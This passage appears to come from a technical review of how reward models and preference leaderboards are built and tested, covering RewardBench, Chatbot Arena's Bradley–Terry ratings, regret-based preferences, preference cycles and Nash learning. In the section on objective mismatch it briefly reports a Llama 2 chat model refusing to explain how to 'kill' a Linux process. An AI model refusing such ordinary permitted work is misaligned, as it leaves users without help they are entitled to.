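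One part of RewardBench 2, called Ties, allows several right answers. Its 102 questions include "Name a color of the rainbow". The score depends partly on whether every right answer outscores every wrong one, and partly on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. A reward model that gives red 5, green 4, blue 2 and brown 1 passes the first check. It fails the second, because the right answers span 3 points and blue leads brown by only 1. The second check measures relative distances, so it can detect an arbitrary preference for red, but multiplying every score by ten would not change the result. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a study of AI judges that pick the best of four answers, dropped Ties because it did not fit that setup.

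### Whether accuracy predicts the trained model

In *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), Lambert and Calandra warned that developers assume, without proof, that reward-model scores are linked to the quality of the trained model. They called this problem objective mismatch, a term from research on agents that learn to predict their surroundings, where the most accurate predictor is not always the most useful. Developers train the reward model to agree with labels, train the language model to raise the reward, and then judge the result by other tests, so success at one stage may not carry over to the next. Their examples included a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. The paper argued that the mismatch exists but did not measure it.

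Later experiments suggest that the answer depends partly on how training uses the scores. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had nine reward models score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they paired the highest-scoring answer, as the chosen one, with a rejected answer of random rank. They used DPO to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each reward model's pairs, and visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the results. A reward model's accuracy on earlier Arena votes best predicted how the trained model would do, and the study's measures reached a correlation of 0.77 with the outcome. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with it. But the researchers had picked reward models that were popular and did well on RewardBench, and with only nine models of similar quality, a correlation can easily have the wrong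 sign.

This design favored accuracy as a metric in two ways. DPO received only the order of the answers, so badly scaled scores could do no harm. The accuracy test and the final votes also came from the same website, so the test reflected the tastes of people similar to the final voters.

Best-of-N sampling also uses only the order of a reward model's scores. When Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, the models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with average performance on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions.

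PPO uses the size of the scores as well as their order, and here the benchmark predicted much less. Malik and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B SFT, an instruction-tuned model that averaged 54.1 on their tests, with 17 reward models. Four of them show the pattern:

| Reward model's starting point | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
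| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, with a high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, deliberately bad | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The benchmark identified the reward models that would do real damage. But among the nine good ones that matched the language model's family and training prompts, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7 while results stayed between 59.5 and 60.7, with no upward trend. The reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved the language model, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the reward model's different starting point, not to the scale of its scores. Other reward-model benchmarks did not reveal the problem either. Across these 17 models, scores on RewardBench 2 and four other tests correlated with one another at 0.89 to 0.98, so their agreement adds little independent support.

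Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identified one way in which accurate scores can fail. Training learns from differences between the scores of answers that the language model is likely to write. They measured these differences by the reward variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

and proved that when it is low, reward can rise only slowly. The minimum training time in their theorem grows as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold smaller variance raises the minimum tenfold. A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give all the likely ones nearly the same score.

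To test this, the researchers treated an existing reward model as the truth and trained five others to imitate it. They made a sixth by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate. The other five each correctly ranked between 59 and 66 per cent of pairs of the language model's own answers. Yet when they used each of the six to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, the perfectly accurate one raised true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on answers from other models. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

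The negative correlation is partly due to the sixth reward model, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. They note that accuracy often helps, and their longer runs support this, since true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell with the less accurate reward models. In a second experiment with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, the best choice differed from one language model to another, so no single ranking can identify the best reward model for every language model.

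Developers still use accuracy partly because measuring it takes little compute. Testing a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters on RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes, while each of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs took two days on 16 graphics processors, or 768 GPU-hours. That makes accuracy a good first filter. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

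### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

In May 2023, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues launched a leaderboard that ranks language models by public vote (*Chatbot Arena*, 2023). A visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then chooses "A is better", "B is better", "tie" or "both are bad", according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of the voters. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

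The first ratings used the Elo system from chess, which predicts that A will beat B with probability

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

After each vote, Elo adjusts both ratings in proportion to the error in its prediction. Recent votes therefore count more than old ones, which makes sense for a chess player who improves but not for a language model that stays the same. In *Chatbot Arena*, a December 2023 update, LMSYS announced that it would instead fit Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes at once. The new method gave better estimates of uncertainty and almost the same ranking. The similar rankings are weak evidence for the logistic curve, because both methods use that curve, with different units.

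Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, set out the calculation. The site shows some pairs of models more often than others, so each vote gets a weight of one divided by the chance of showing that pair. The fitted scores ξ are those that minimize the weighted logistic loss, the same loss that trains a reward model. Code from the site that bryanyzhu (2024), in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, reproduces uses the chess constants, which amount to

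$$R = 1000+\frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\xi$$

A gap of 1 on the logistic scale is 174 rating points, and a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64 per cent of votes.

LMSYS counted a tie as half a win for each side. This choice can matter more than the curve. If A wins 60 votes, loses 20 and ties 20, the count becomes 70 to 30 and A leads by 147 points, compared with 191 if the ties are dropped. If A wins 30, loses 10 and ties 60, the lead is only 70 points with ties but still 191 without them. Neither method can use the difference between "tie" and "both are bad", because the ratings describe only how models compare.

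Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that the Bradley–Terry formula may be wrong, and they calculated margins of error with a method that remains valid if it is. These margins describe how precisely the votes determine the best-fitting scores, but not how well those scores fit the votes. The researchers tested the margins on votes simulated from the Bradley–Terry formula itself. They also estimated the win rate for each pair of language models directly, so anyone can compare those rates with the formula's predictions. Few preference datasets allow this comparison, because they rarely contain many votes on the same pair of answers.

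In 2023 LMSYS rated the March version of GPT-4 at 1201 and the June version at 1152. It suspected that the March version's rating might have benefited because that version had never been compared with the newer models. If the rating formula were exactly right, the choice of opponents would make no difference on average. To check, LMSYS put the March version back on the site, and its win rates remained strong after 1,000 new votes.

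### When another curve would change the order

If each pair of models is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks the models by total wins, and its formula determines only the spacing between them. Frick and colleagues showed each pair of their trained models roughly equally often, so the logistic curve had little effect on their ranking.

The choice of curve matters more when models face different opponents. Suppose A beats M in 80 per cent of votes and M beats W in 80 per cent, while a new model, X, has faced only W and wins 95 per cent. The logistic curve predicts that A would beat W 94.1 per cent of the time, so X ranks 30 points above A. Thurstone's normal curve predicts 95.4 per cent, so X ranks below A. Arena reduces the risk that rankings depend on the curve by mostly pairing models of similar strength, for which the two curves give nearly the same predictions.

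The way companies submit models can distort the ratings far more. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that the site let a few companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the one they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real site confirmed that a developer could get a higher score even by submitting identical or nearly identical models.

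Choosing among versions can also find a better model, and users benefit from that part of the gain. The rest is luck, and selecting for it violates the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that the published results are an unbiased sample. Changing the link function would not fix this, because the highest of ten noisy ratings tends to be too high under any formula. Rating the chosen version only on new votes would remove the advantage due to luck.

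The site later became a company, LMArena, which renamed itself Arena in January 2026. The company released *Arena-Rank*, an open-source package for calculating all its leaderboards, which includes the Bradley–Terry model and an extension that adjusts for style. It has also developed versions for competitors made up of several parts, and these use the same logistic loss.

### Adjusting for length and style

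Voters may favour a long or heavily formatted answer whatever its content. In the general form that Fang and colleagues describe, a style adjustment adds a term to the difference between the scores:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(u_A-u_B+v\,(x_A-x_B)\big)$$

Here u is a model's score after the adjustment, x measures a feature of its answer such as length, and v is the feature's effect, estimated from all the votes. If model A wins 60 per cent of votes against model B but the extra length of its answers accounts for the whole lead, the adjusted scores are equal. Using a single v assumes that extra length has the same effect whether the visitor wanted a limerick or a legal summary. The adjustment can also lower a model's score when its answers are longer because they are more complete.

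AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a language model judges each answer against one from a fixed baseline, has a similar correction. Models could raise their win rates by writing more, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) set out to prevent this. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the method as a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The corrected win rate is the average prediction with the effect of length removed. For example, a 60 per cent win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. If length contributed 0.30 of that, the corrected win rate would be 53 per cent.

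The length correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98, which suggests that the automatic judge had favoured longer answers more than human voters did. This increase is good evidence for correcting the judge, but not for using the logistic curve in particular, because rank correlation depends only on the order of the models.

### Training and evaluating under the same formula

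Using the same formula for reward models and Arena ratings can hide some errors. If three language models beat one another in a cycle by equal margins, Arena would give them equal ratings, and a developer who looked only at the ratings would see a three-way tie. A reward model would likewise give equal scores to three answers with the same pattern of preferences. Averaging can also hide divided opinion in both cases. The evaluations also depend on one another. RewardBench takes some of its chat items from AlpacaEval, whose developers measure it against Arena. Frick and colleagues used Arena votes both to test reward models and to judge the results.

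Even a perfect fit to Arena's votes wouldn't show that the Bradley-Terry formula works for reward models. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that a leaderboard estimates the strengths of a limited set of competitors, each with many matches. A reward model has the harder task of predicting scores for answers that nobody has compared.

But some failures show up despite the shared formula. If a wrong assumption made a language model's answers worse, the model would lose more votes and its rating would fall. Any cycle would still appear in the raw win rates. Tests with checkable answers, including many that Malik and colleagues used after PPO, do not use a model of preference.

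The greater disadvantage for alternatives is that the quick tests can't detect some of their improvements. A reward model with more accurate probabilities but the same ranking gets the same RewardBench score. To show that the probabilities help, a researcher has to train language models with both reward models, which takes hundreds of GPU-hours per run, while a developer who keeps the logistic loss can publish a benchmark score after eight minutes.

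## Tests of the logistic likelihood, 2022 to 2026

Fitting a reward model with the logistic loss assumes that people judge by the quantity the score represents, that the logistic curve correctly converts gaps in that quantity into choice probabilities, and that some set of fixed scores can describe the choices. The early RLHF papers adopted all three assumptions together, but since 2022 researchers have tested them separately.

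### Summed reward or regret

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person comparing two clips of behaviour prefers the one with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argued that people also care where a clip starts and ends. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The scrape is the only event in either clip that reduces the reward, so the first clip has the larger sum even though its car is about to crash.

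Their alternative quantity is regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let V*(s) be the most reward an agent can still collect from state s. If actions have predictable results, a clip that starts in state s₀ and ends in state sₙ has

$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_0)-\Big[\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_n)\Big]$$

Suppose a delivery van could still earn 40 points from its starting position. In one clip, it loses 2 points to fuel and reaches a place from which it can earn 42, so its regret is 0. In another, it loses 2 points driving the wrong way and reaches a place from which it can earn only 38, so its regret is 4. The summed reward is −2 in both clips, so a model based on summed reward predicts that people will choose each clip equally often. A model that applies the same logistic curve to regret predicts that 98 per cent will choose the first. Because both models use the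 same curve, comparing them tests only whether summed reward or regret better predicts people's choices.

Knox and colleagues taught online workers a game of this kind on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination was worth 50 points, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each step usually cost 1 or 2. The workers then compared short clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Predicting these preferences from summed reward gave a loss of 0.62, and predicting them from regret gave 0.57, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. These losses equate to giving the workers' actual answers probabilities of 54, 57 and 50 per cent. Regret was clearly the better predictor, but neither quantity predicted individual choices well.

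When training sets were small, reward functions learned under the regret assumption produced near-optimal driving more often than those learned under the summed-reward assumption, but both always did so when the sets were large. The researchers had also collected a second round of comparisons solely to help the summed-reward method, which without them produced worse driving than a random policy.

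That weakness arises partly because summed reward can leave the goal undetermined. Suppose a player loses 1 point per step until a van arrives, and 2 points are then added to the reward for every step. The totals for two clips of equal length rise by the same amount, so the predicted choices between them stay the same. But the player now gains 1 point per step, so the best plan is for the van never to arrive.

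These results give little reason to doubt ordinary chat training. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that the two assumptions make identical predictions when both clips start in the same state, run to the end and contain no chance events. Two complete answers to one prompt meet all three conditions. The difference could matter for partial answers, or for an agent whose actions have uncertain results.

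### Changing the labellers to fit the formula

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to reduce the mismatch by making people's answers fit the formula. Using the same delivery game, they tested three interventions: displaying each clip's summed reward or regret, training people to calculate it, and rewording the question. The table gives the share of choices that went to the clip with the higher summed reward or the lower regret, first in a control group and then after the intervention.

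| Intervention | People per group | Choices that fit summed reward | Choices that fit regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training people to use it | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training in one game, testing in another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In every control group, regret predicted choices better than summed reward did, which supports the 2022 finding. The interventions could also change answers substantially. Replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices about 10 points towards summed reward. A question about better decision-making did not move them towards regret. Training people to use regret did not carry over to a new game, and those people reported more trouble concentrating.

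The training result is less impressive than it looks, because the trained groups also answered a different question. The summed-reward group, for example, was asked which path had the highest "score so far", so the experiment partly measured whether people can follow an instruction. The group could follow this one despite only partly agreeing with it. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, its members averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. The regret group averaged 6.3 for its own rule.

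After people learned to choose by summed reward, the reward functions fitted to their answers performed worse than those fitted to the control group's answers, despite the closer fit. The researchers attribute this to the undetermined goal described above.

Instructions to labellers already shape every preference dataset, so developers can legitimately choose instructions that suit the algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare labelling to answering a survey, where the wording is part of the measurement. But once a developer has trained labellers to follow a formula, the formula's good fit is no longer evidence of what they would prefer without that training.

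The paper gives two reasons why someone might keep using summed reward after regret had beaten it. The first is simplicity. To calculate regret, an algorithm must work out the best possible behaviour under a reward function that is still changing, while summed reward needs only addition. The second is "the amount of research that has been built upon it". This is path dependence, and unlike simplicity it would not be a reason if the field were starting again. The paper adds that the usual method for language models can be derived from either assumption, so developers of chatbots have little to gain from switching.

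### When the order of the scores is enough

Even if the score measures the right quantity, the logistic curve may be unnecessary. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* argues that a reward model only has to give better answers higher scores, a property it calls order consistency. Best-of-N sampling, for example, picks the answer with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters.

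The paper therefore tests a simpler method. It splits each pair, marks the chosen answer "won" and the rejected answer "lost", and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the mark from one answer at a time. The log-odds of "won" become the score. The method needs no formula for comparing two answers, and it works with standard tools such as decision trees. The paper also proves that a model that matches the labels closely enough will mostly match the true order, provided that labellers make fewer mistakes as the gap between answers grows. The logistic and normal curves both satisfy this condition, as do many others.

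More than 12,000 runs compared the classifier with the Bradley–Terry loss, using answers from six language models and prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Existing reward models supplied the "true" scores and the simulated labels. For each test prompt, the newly trained reward model picked the answer it scored highest out of 500, and the researchers checked that answer's true score. The classifier generally did better, and its performance fell less when labels were poor or scarce. The Bradley–Terry loss did better when fewer than 10 per cent of labels were wrong.

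In the tests of label quality, the simulated labellers made mistakes at exactly the rates that a logistic curve predicts. The Bradley–Terry model therefore described the data correctly, yet it often did worse than the alternatives. This is good evidence that having the right curve matters less than other properties of a loss, such as how it copes with noise, but it doesn't show whether the curve describes people. The reward models were small networks or decision trees working from numerical summaries of each answer, so the ranking might differ for the large networks that developers usually train.

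The same study questioned the practice of comparing only answers to the same prompt, since neither method requires it. Pairs drawn from different prompts produced better reward models, especially when answers to a single prompt were too similar for the labeller to rank reliably. However, the labeller was simulated and already had a score for every answer. A person may have no sensible way to compare answers to unrelated prompts, such as a limerick and tax advice.

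### When the size of the scores matters

Training that maximizes an average score depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, and Knox and colleagues give an example of why this matters. A safe action always earns 0, while a risky action is equally likely to earn a prize or −10. If the prize is 11, the risky action is better on average, and if it is 9, the safe one is. Someone who compares the outcomes without error will rank the prize first, 0 second and −10 last in both cases, so no number of such comparisons can show which action is better.

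A language model faces a similar choice when it can either hedge or guess. If a hedge scores 0, a correct guess 11 and a wrong guess −10, training will favour guessing when the model's guesses are right half the time. If a correct guess scores 9 instead, training will favour hedging.

Inconsistent labels help measure the gap between two answers, because people contradict one another more often when the answers are close. The link function converts the win rate into a gap. If the logistic and normal curves are scaled so that both give 73 per cent for a gap of 1, a win rate of 95 per cent means a gap of 2.9 under the logistic curve and 2.7 under the normal curve. A win rate of 99.9 per cent means a gap of 6.9 under the logistic curve and 5.0 under the normal curve.

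The choice between a logistic and a normal curve can change what a model learns. Suppose labellers prefer a correct guess to a hedge 95 per cent of the time, and a hedge to a wrong guess 99.9 per cent of the time. With logistic scores, guessing earns a higher average score than hedging if the model is right more than 70 per cent of the time. With normal scores, the threshold is 65 per cent. A model that is right two-thirds of the time would therefore learn to hedge with logistic scores and to guess with normal ones. But the results differ only in the narrow range between the two thresholds, and careless mistakes by labellers would make a true rate of 99.9 per cent very hard to measure.

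Large gaps in score are also hard to estimate, whichever curve the model uses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* proves that a reward model with enough data recovers the true gaps when the logistic assumption holds. But when one response wins almost every comparison, a small error in its estimated win rate becomes a large error in the score gap, because the log-odds rise steeply near 100 per cent.

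The size of the scores also determines how strongly the best policy under the KL penalty favours the better answer. With β = 1 and two answers that the reference model gives equally often, widening the gap between their scores from 1 to 3 raises the better answer's share from 73 to 95 per cent. With β = 0.1, its share exceeds 99.9 per cent in both cases. The size of the scores then mainly affects how fast the model learns, as Razin and colleagues found.

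### Learning the curve or doing without it

Researchers can estimate the curve from data instead of assuming it is logistic. The method in Yamasaki's *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) starts with the logistic curve and fits a score to each competitor. It then keeps the scores fixed and finds the non-decreasing curve that best matches the observed win rates. If score gaps of 1, 2 and 3 have win rates of 60, 80 and 70 per cent, the method averages the last two, and the curve passes through 60, 75 and 75. The method then refits the scores to the new curve and repeats both steps. The error on the training data never rises between rounds.

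In tests with simulated data and with results from English football, American baseball and men's tennis, this method could improve both the predicted win rates and the rankings. It has drawbacks that the logistic curve avoids. After the first round, the search for scores may settle on a solution that isn't the best. The fitted curve can also reach exactly 0, in which case a single upset in new data makes the usual loss infinite.

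The method suits leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which compare the same models many times. It would be uninformative on a preference dataset in which each answer appears in only one pair with one label, because any scores that rank the chosen answer above the rejected one would fit perfectly with a curve that jumps straight from 0 to 1.

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) avoids estimating the curve. Its algorithm makes a small random change to the model's parameters and collects samples from the old and new versions. A judge repeatedly compares a batch from one with a batch from the other. The algorithm then moves the parameters in the direction of the change if the new version wins most of the comparisons, and in the opposite direction if it loses most of them. The judge's curve can have almost any smooth, symmetrical shape, as long as the better batch is more likely to win.

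Zhang and Ying prove that the method converges, but their bound on the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which is discouraging for a model with billions of them. The judge must also assess whole batches, and people are unlikely to average many answers accurately. If the logistic curve is roughly right, a method that assumes it makes much better use of each label.

Both methods still assume that every competitor or answer has a score.

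### When no set of scores fits

Suppose that, among three answers to one prompt, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60 per cent of the time. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score. Equal scores predict 50 per cent for every pair. A wins 10 percentage points more often than predicted against B, which pushes its score up, and 10 points less often than predicted against C, which pushes its score down by the same amount. The effects on B and C cancel in the same way, so equal scores minimise the loss. The minimum is unique, apart from adding the same constant to all three scores.

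The problem is hard to detect from the loss, which is 0.693 per comparison, when a model that predicted the true rates would get 0.673. A developer would probably put so small a difference down to disagreement among labellers.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the exact condition for a Bradley–Terry model to represent a dataset. There must be a positive number h for each answer such that, for every pair in the data,

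$$\frac{P(A\text{ beats }B)}{P(B\text{ beats }A)}=\frac{h(A)}{h(B)}$$

The odds around any loop must multiply to 1, because each h appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. In the cycle above, the odds are 1.5 at each step, so they multiply to 3.375.

Cycles are the most extreme violation of the condition, but a dataset without any can still violate it. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60 per cent of the time, the ranking is consistent, but the odds around the loop multiply to 1.5 instead of 1. Bradley–Terry would require A to beat C 69 per cent of the time.

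When the condition fails, training finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones, measured by KL divergence and weighted by how often each pair occurs in the data. (This is separate from the KL penalty on the language model.) The scores therefore depend on which comparisons the developer collected. Suppose 45 per cent of the labels in the 60 per cent cycle compare A with B, 45 per cent compare B with C, and only 10 per cent compare C with A. The best fit ranks A first, B second and C third, and predicts that A beats C 61 per cent of the time, although the true rate is 40 per cent. Chatbot Arena's weighting of votes reduces this problem, but reward-model training normally has no such correction.

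Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way of collecting data that always satisfies the condition. If the chosen and rejected answers come from two separate sources, drawn independently for each prompt, Bradley–Terry fits exactly, and the score is the logarithm of

$$\frac{\text{probability that the "chosen" source writes the answer}}{\text{probability that the "rejected" source writes it}}$$

A developer can arrange this by labelling a strong model's answers "chosen" and a weak model's "rejected". Suppose the strong model uses bullet points in 80 per cent of its answers and the weak one in 20 per cent, and the reward model detects no other difference. When only one answer in a pair has bullets, the reward model will correctly give it a 94 per cent chance of being the chosen one. The reward model then fits the data perfectly, even though nobody has expressed a preference for bullet points.

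### Counting cycles

Tversky had shown with gambles that preference cycles are possible, but not how common they are in comparisons of text. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes non-transitive preferences as prevalent across diverse populations and cites earlier work in support. One reason to expect cycles is that majority preferences can be cyclic even if every person in the population has a consistent ranking.

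A raw count of cycles can greatly exaggerate the problem, because random error also produces cycles. If labellers have no preference among three answers and each pair gets one label, the labels form a cycle 25 per cent of the time, even though Bradley–Terry holds exactly. If labellers instead prefer A to B 70 per cent of the time, B to C 70 per cent and A to C 84.5 per cent, their preferences also fit Bradley–Terry, but about 15 per cent of triples would still show a cycle.

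Single labels can also hide a real cycle. If each preference in a cycle holds 60 per cent of the time, the cycle would appear in 28 per cent of triples, barely more than the 25 per cent that indifference produces. Confirming that the preferences differ from an even split takes about 200 labels for each of the three pairs. Most preference datasets lack these repeated labels, so they cannot show how often real cycles occur, or whether they occur at all. An AI judge can supply repeated labels cheaply, which makes its own cycles much easier to measure, but they may not match those of the people it stands in for.

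### Training without a score

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the score with a general preference model, a network that takes two answers together and outputs the probability that people prefer the first. The network can represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because its predictions for the three pairs don't have to fit a single ranking.

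Without scores, training needs a different goal. As Wang and colleagues explain, Nash learning treats alignment as a game between two language models, each of which tries to write the answer that people prefer. The goal is the Nash equilibrium, a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}P(\pi_1\succ\pi_2)$$

In the 60 per cent cycle, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. Standard RLHF would score the three answers equally, leaving only the KL penalty, which keeps the policy at the reference model. If the reference model writes A 80 per cent of the time and B and C 10 per cent each, an opponent that always writes C will win 57 per cent of comparisons against it.

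The two methods can also disagree when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 51 per cent of the time, while B beats C 90 per cent of the time. The equilibrium always gives A, because nothing beats it more than half the time. If all pairs are equally common, Bradley–Terry ranks by total wins and puts B first. Some people would consider B the better choice, because it loses only narrowly to A and beats C far more often than A does. Using a general preference model means choosing a new rule for combining preferences, and that rule needs its own justification.

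The game is also harder to solve. Ordinary training methods tend to circle the equilibrium, and only the average of all the models along the way approaches it, which is impractical to compute when each model is a large language model. Munos and colleagues avoided the circling by mixing the current model with the reference model, but according to Wang and colleagues this reaches only the equilibrium of a game that includes a KL penalty. Magnetic Preference Optimization solves a series of such games, resetting the reference model to the latest solution each time. Wang and colleagues prove that their solutions approach the equilibrium of the original game. Nash learning drops the logistic curve and the single score but still relies on KL divergence during training.

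Comparing answers directly also takes more computation. Scoring 16 answers takes 16 evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 120.

### Accurate comparisons and wrong probabilities

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) shows what can go wrong when developers infer more from the fitted numbers than the comparisons support. The researchers trained a small language model to predict what would happen when a simulated robot arm pushed a cube past another object. The model gave a probability to each of 12 outcomes, such as reaching the target or falling off the table. The researchers knew the correct probabilities because they had simulated each push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error. The model was accurate at first, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points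 in the probability of an accident on new layouts.

They then continued its training with comparisons. A truthful automatic judge compared two proposed outcomes with the actual one and picked the closer. The Bradley–Terry loss used the model's own probabilities as the strengths of the two outcomes, so it was a version of the DPO loss with β = 1 and a constant reference. After this training, the model gave 33 to 43 per cent of its probability to outcomes that never occurred for the given push.

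A smaller example shows why. Suppose a ball lands on the left or the right with equal probability, and never in the middle. The judge picks whichever description is closer to where the ball landed, so "left" beats "middle" when the ball lands on the left and loses when it lands on the right. Each wins half the time, and the same is true of the other two pairs. The Bradley–Terry loss is therefore lowest when all three outcomes have equal probability. The model ends up giving a third of its probability to the middle, where the ball never lands, because it has learned how often each description wins rather than how often each event occurs.

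More data did not reduce the misplaced share, which was 33 per cent with 16 comparisons per push and between 38 and 43 per cent with 64 or more. Shi and colleagues had calculated before training that the Bradley–Terry loss would be lowest with about 38 per cent misplaced. Training on the same comparisons with a loss that took account of the judge's rule left about 1 per cent or less misplaced, so the error came from the Bradley–Terry loss and not from a lack of information in the comparisons.

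The model's most likely outcome was still correct about as often as before, so a test of that outcome alone would have missed most of the damage. The practical harm depended on how people used the probabilities. Before the extra training, Shi and colleagues had set a rule that rejected any push with more than a 23 per cent chance of an accident. Under that rule, the share of pushes that the system wrongly rejected rose from 1.7 to about 13 per cent. A new threshold removed this increase, but choosing one requires the true accident rates, which the comparisons were supposed to replace. Four of the 12 outcomes were physically impossible accidents. When the researchers excluded them, about 29 per cent of the probability still went to the wrong outcomes, but the rejection rule's performance fell much less.

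The study covered one small model and one task, and it did not test DPO with an ordinary reference model. Chatbot developers rarely treat a model's answer probabilities as forecasts, so the result is most relevant to systems that learn from judgments of realism or plausibility and then use the fitted probabilities to make decisions. The successful alternative would be hard to apply there, because it relied on the exact rule the judge used to choose, and nobody has such a rule for human labellers.

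## Tests of the single reward, 2021 to 2026

A single score for each answer combines everything one person wants from it, such as accuracy, tone and safety, and also combines the wishes of people who want different things. Either combination can go wrong, even if nobody's preferences contain a cycle and the logistic curve describes each person's choices perfectly.

### Many goals in one number

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximize reward. The reward they meant was a single number, which they thought could represent "weighted combinations of objectives", trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. They regarded methods with several rewards as solutions to special cases. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), disputing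 that a single cumulative reward is the more general approach.

Weighted averages can miss a sensible compromise. Suppose one answer to a question about drug doses scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a second scores 0 for helpfulness and 10 for safety, and a third scores 4 for both. Only the third does tolerably on both, but no weighted average ranks it first, because it always averages 4 and one of the other two always averages at least 5. Ranking the answers by the lower of their two scores would put the third first. That lower score is still a single number, so the example counts against weighted averages but not against scalar rewards in general.

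Adding up rewards over time also limits which tasks a reward can express. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that for some tasks, no reward based only on the current state and action works. For example, suppose an assistant should give one ticket to Ann and one to Ben, but its state doesn't record who got the first. If a ticket for Ann earns a and a ticket for Ben earns b, giving them one each earns a + b, which can't exceed both 2a and 2b, the totals for giving both tickets to Ann or both to Ben. A reward that depends on the whole history avoids the problem. The reward model in RLHF scores the complete answer, so this limit matters less for single replies than for agents that collect a reward at every step.

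*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions a goal must meet for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. The goal must satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) and a fifth axiom about time, which in effect allows the value of a course of events to be split into a reward for the first step and a discounted value for the rest. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes from these conditions that a reward function can encode only goals whose parts are comparable on a common scale.

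An absolute prohibition breaks the continuity axiom. Suppose a developer holds that no gain in helpfulness justifies any risk of helping someone build a biological weapon. An excellent answer earns a reward of 1, a refusal earns 0, and helping with the weapon earns −M. If an answer has probability p of helping with the weapon and is otherwise excellent, its expected reward is 1 − p − pM, which is higher than the reward for refusing whenever p is below 1/(1 + M). With M at 999,999, the model should accept any risk below one in a million. No finite M reproduces the prohibition. A developer might still prefer a finite M, because a model that tolerated no risk would refuse nearly everything.

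### Separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness

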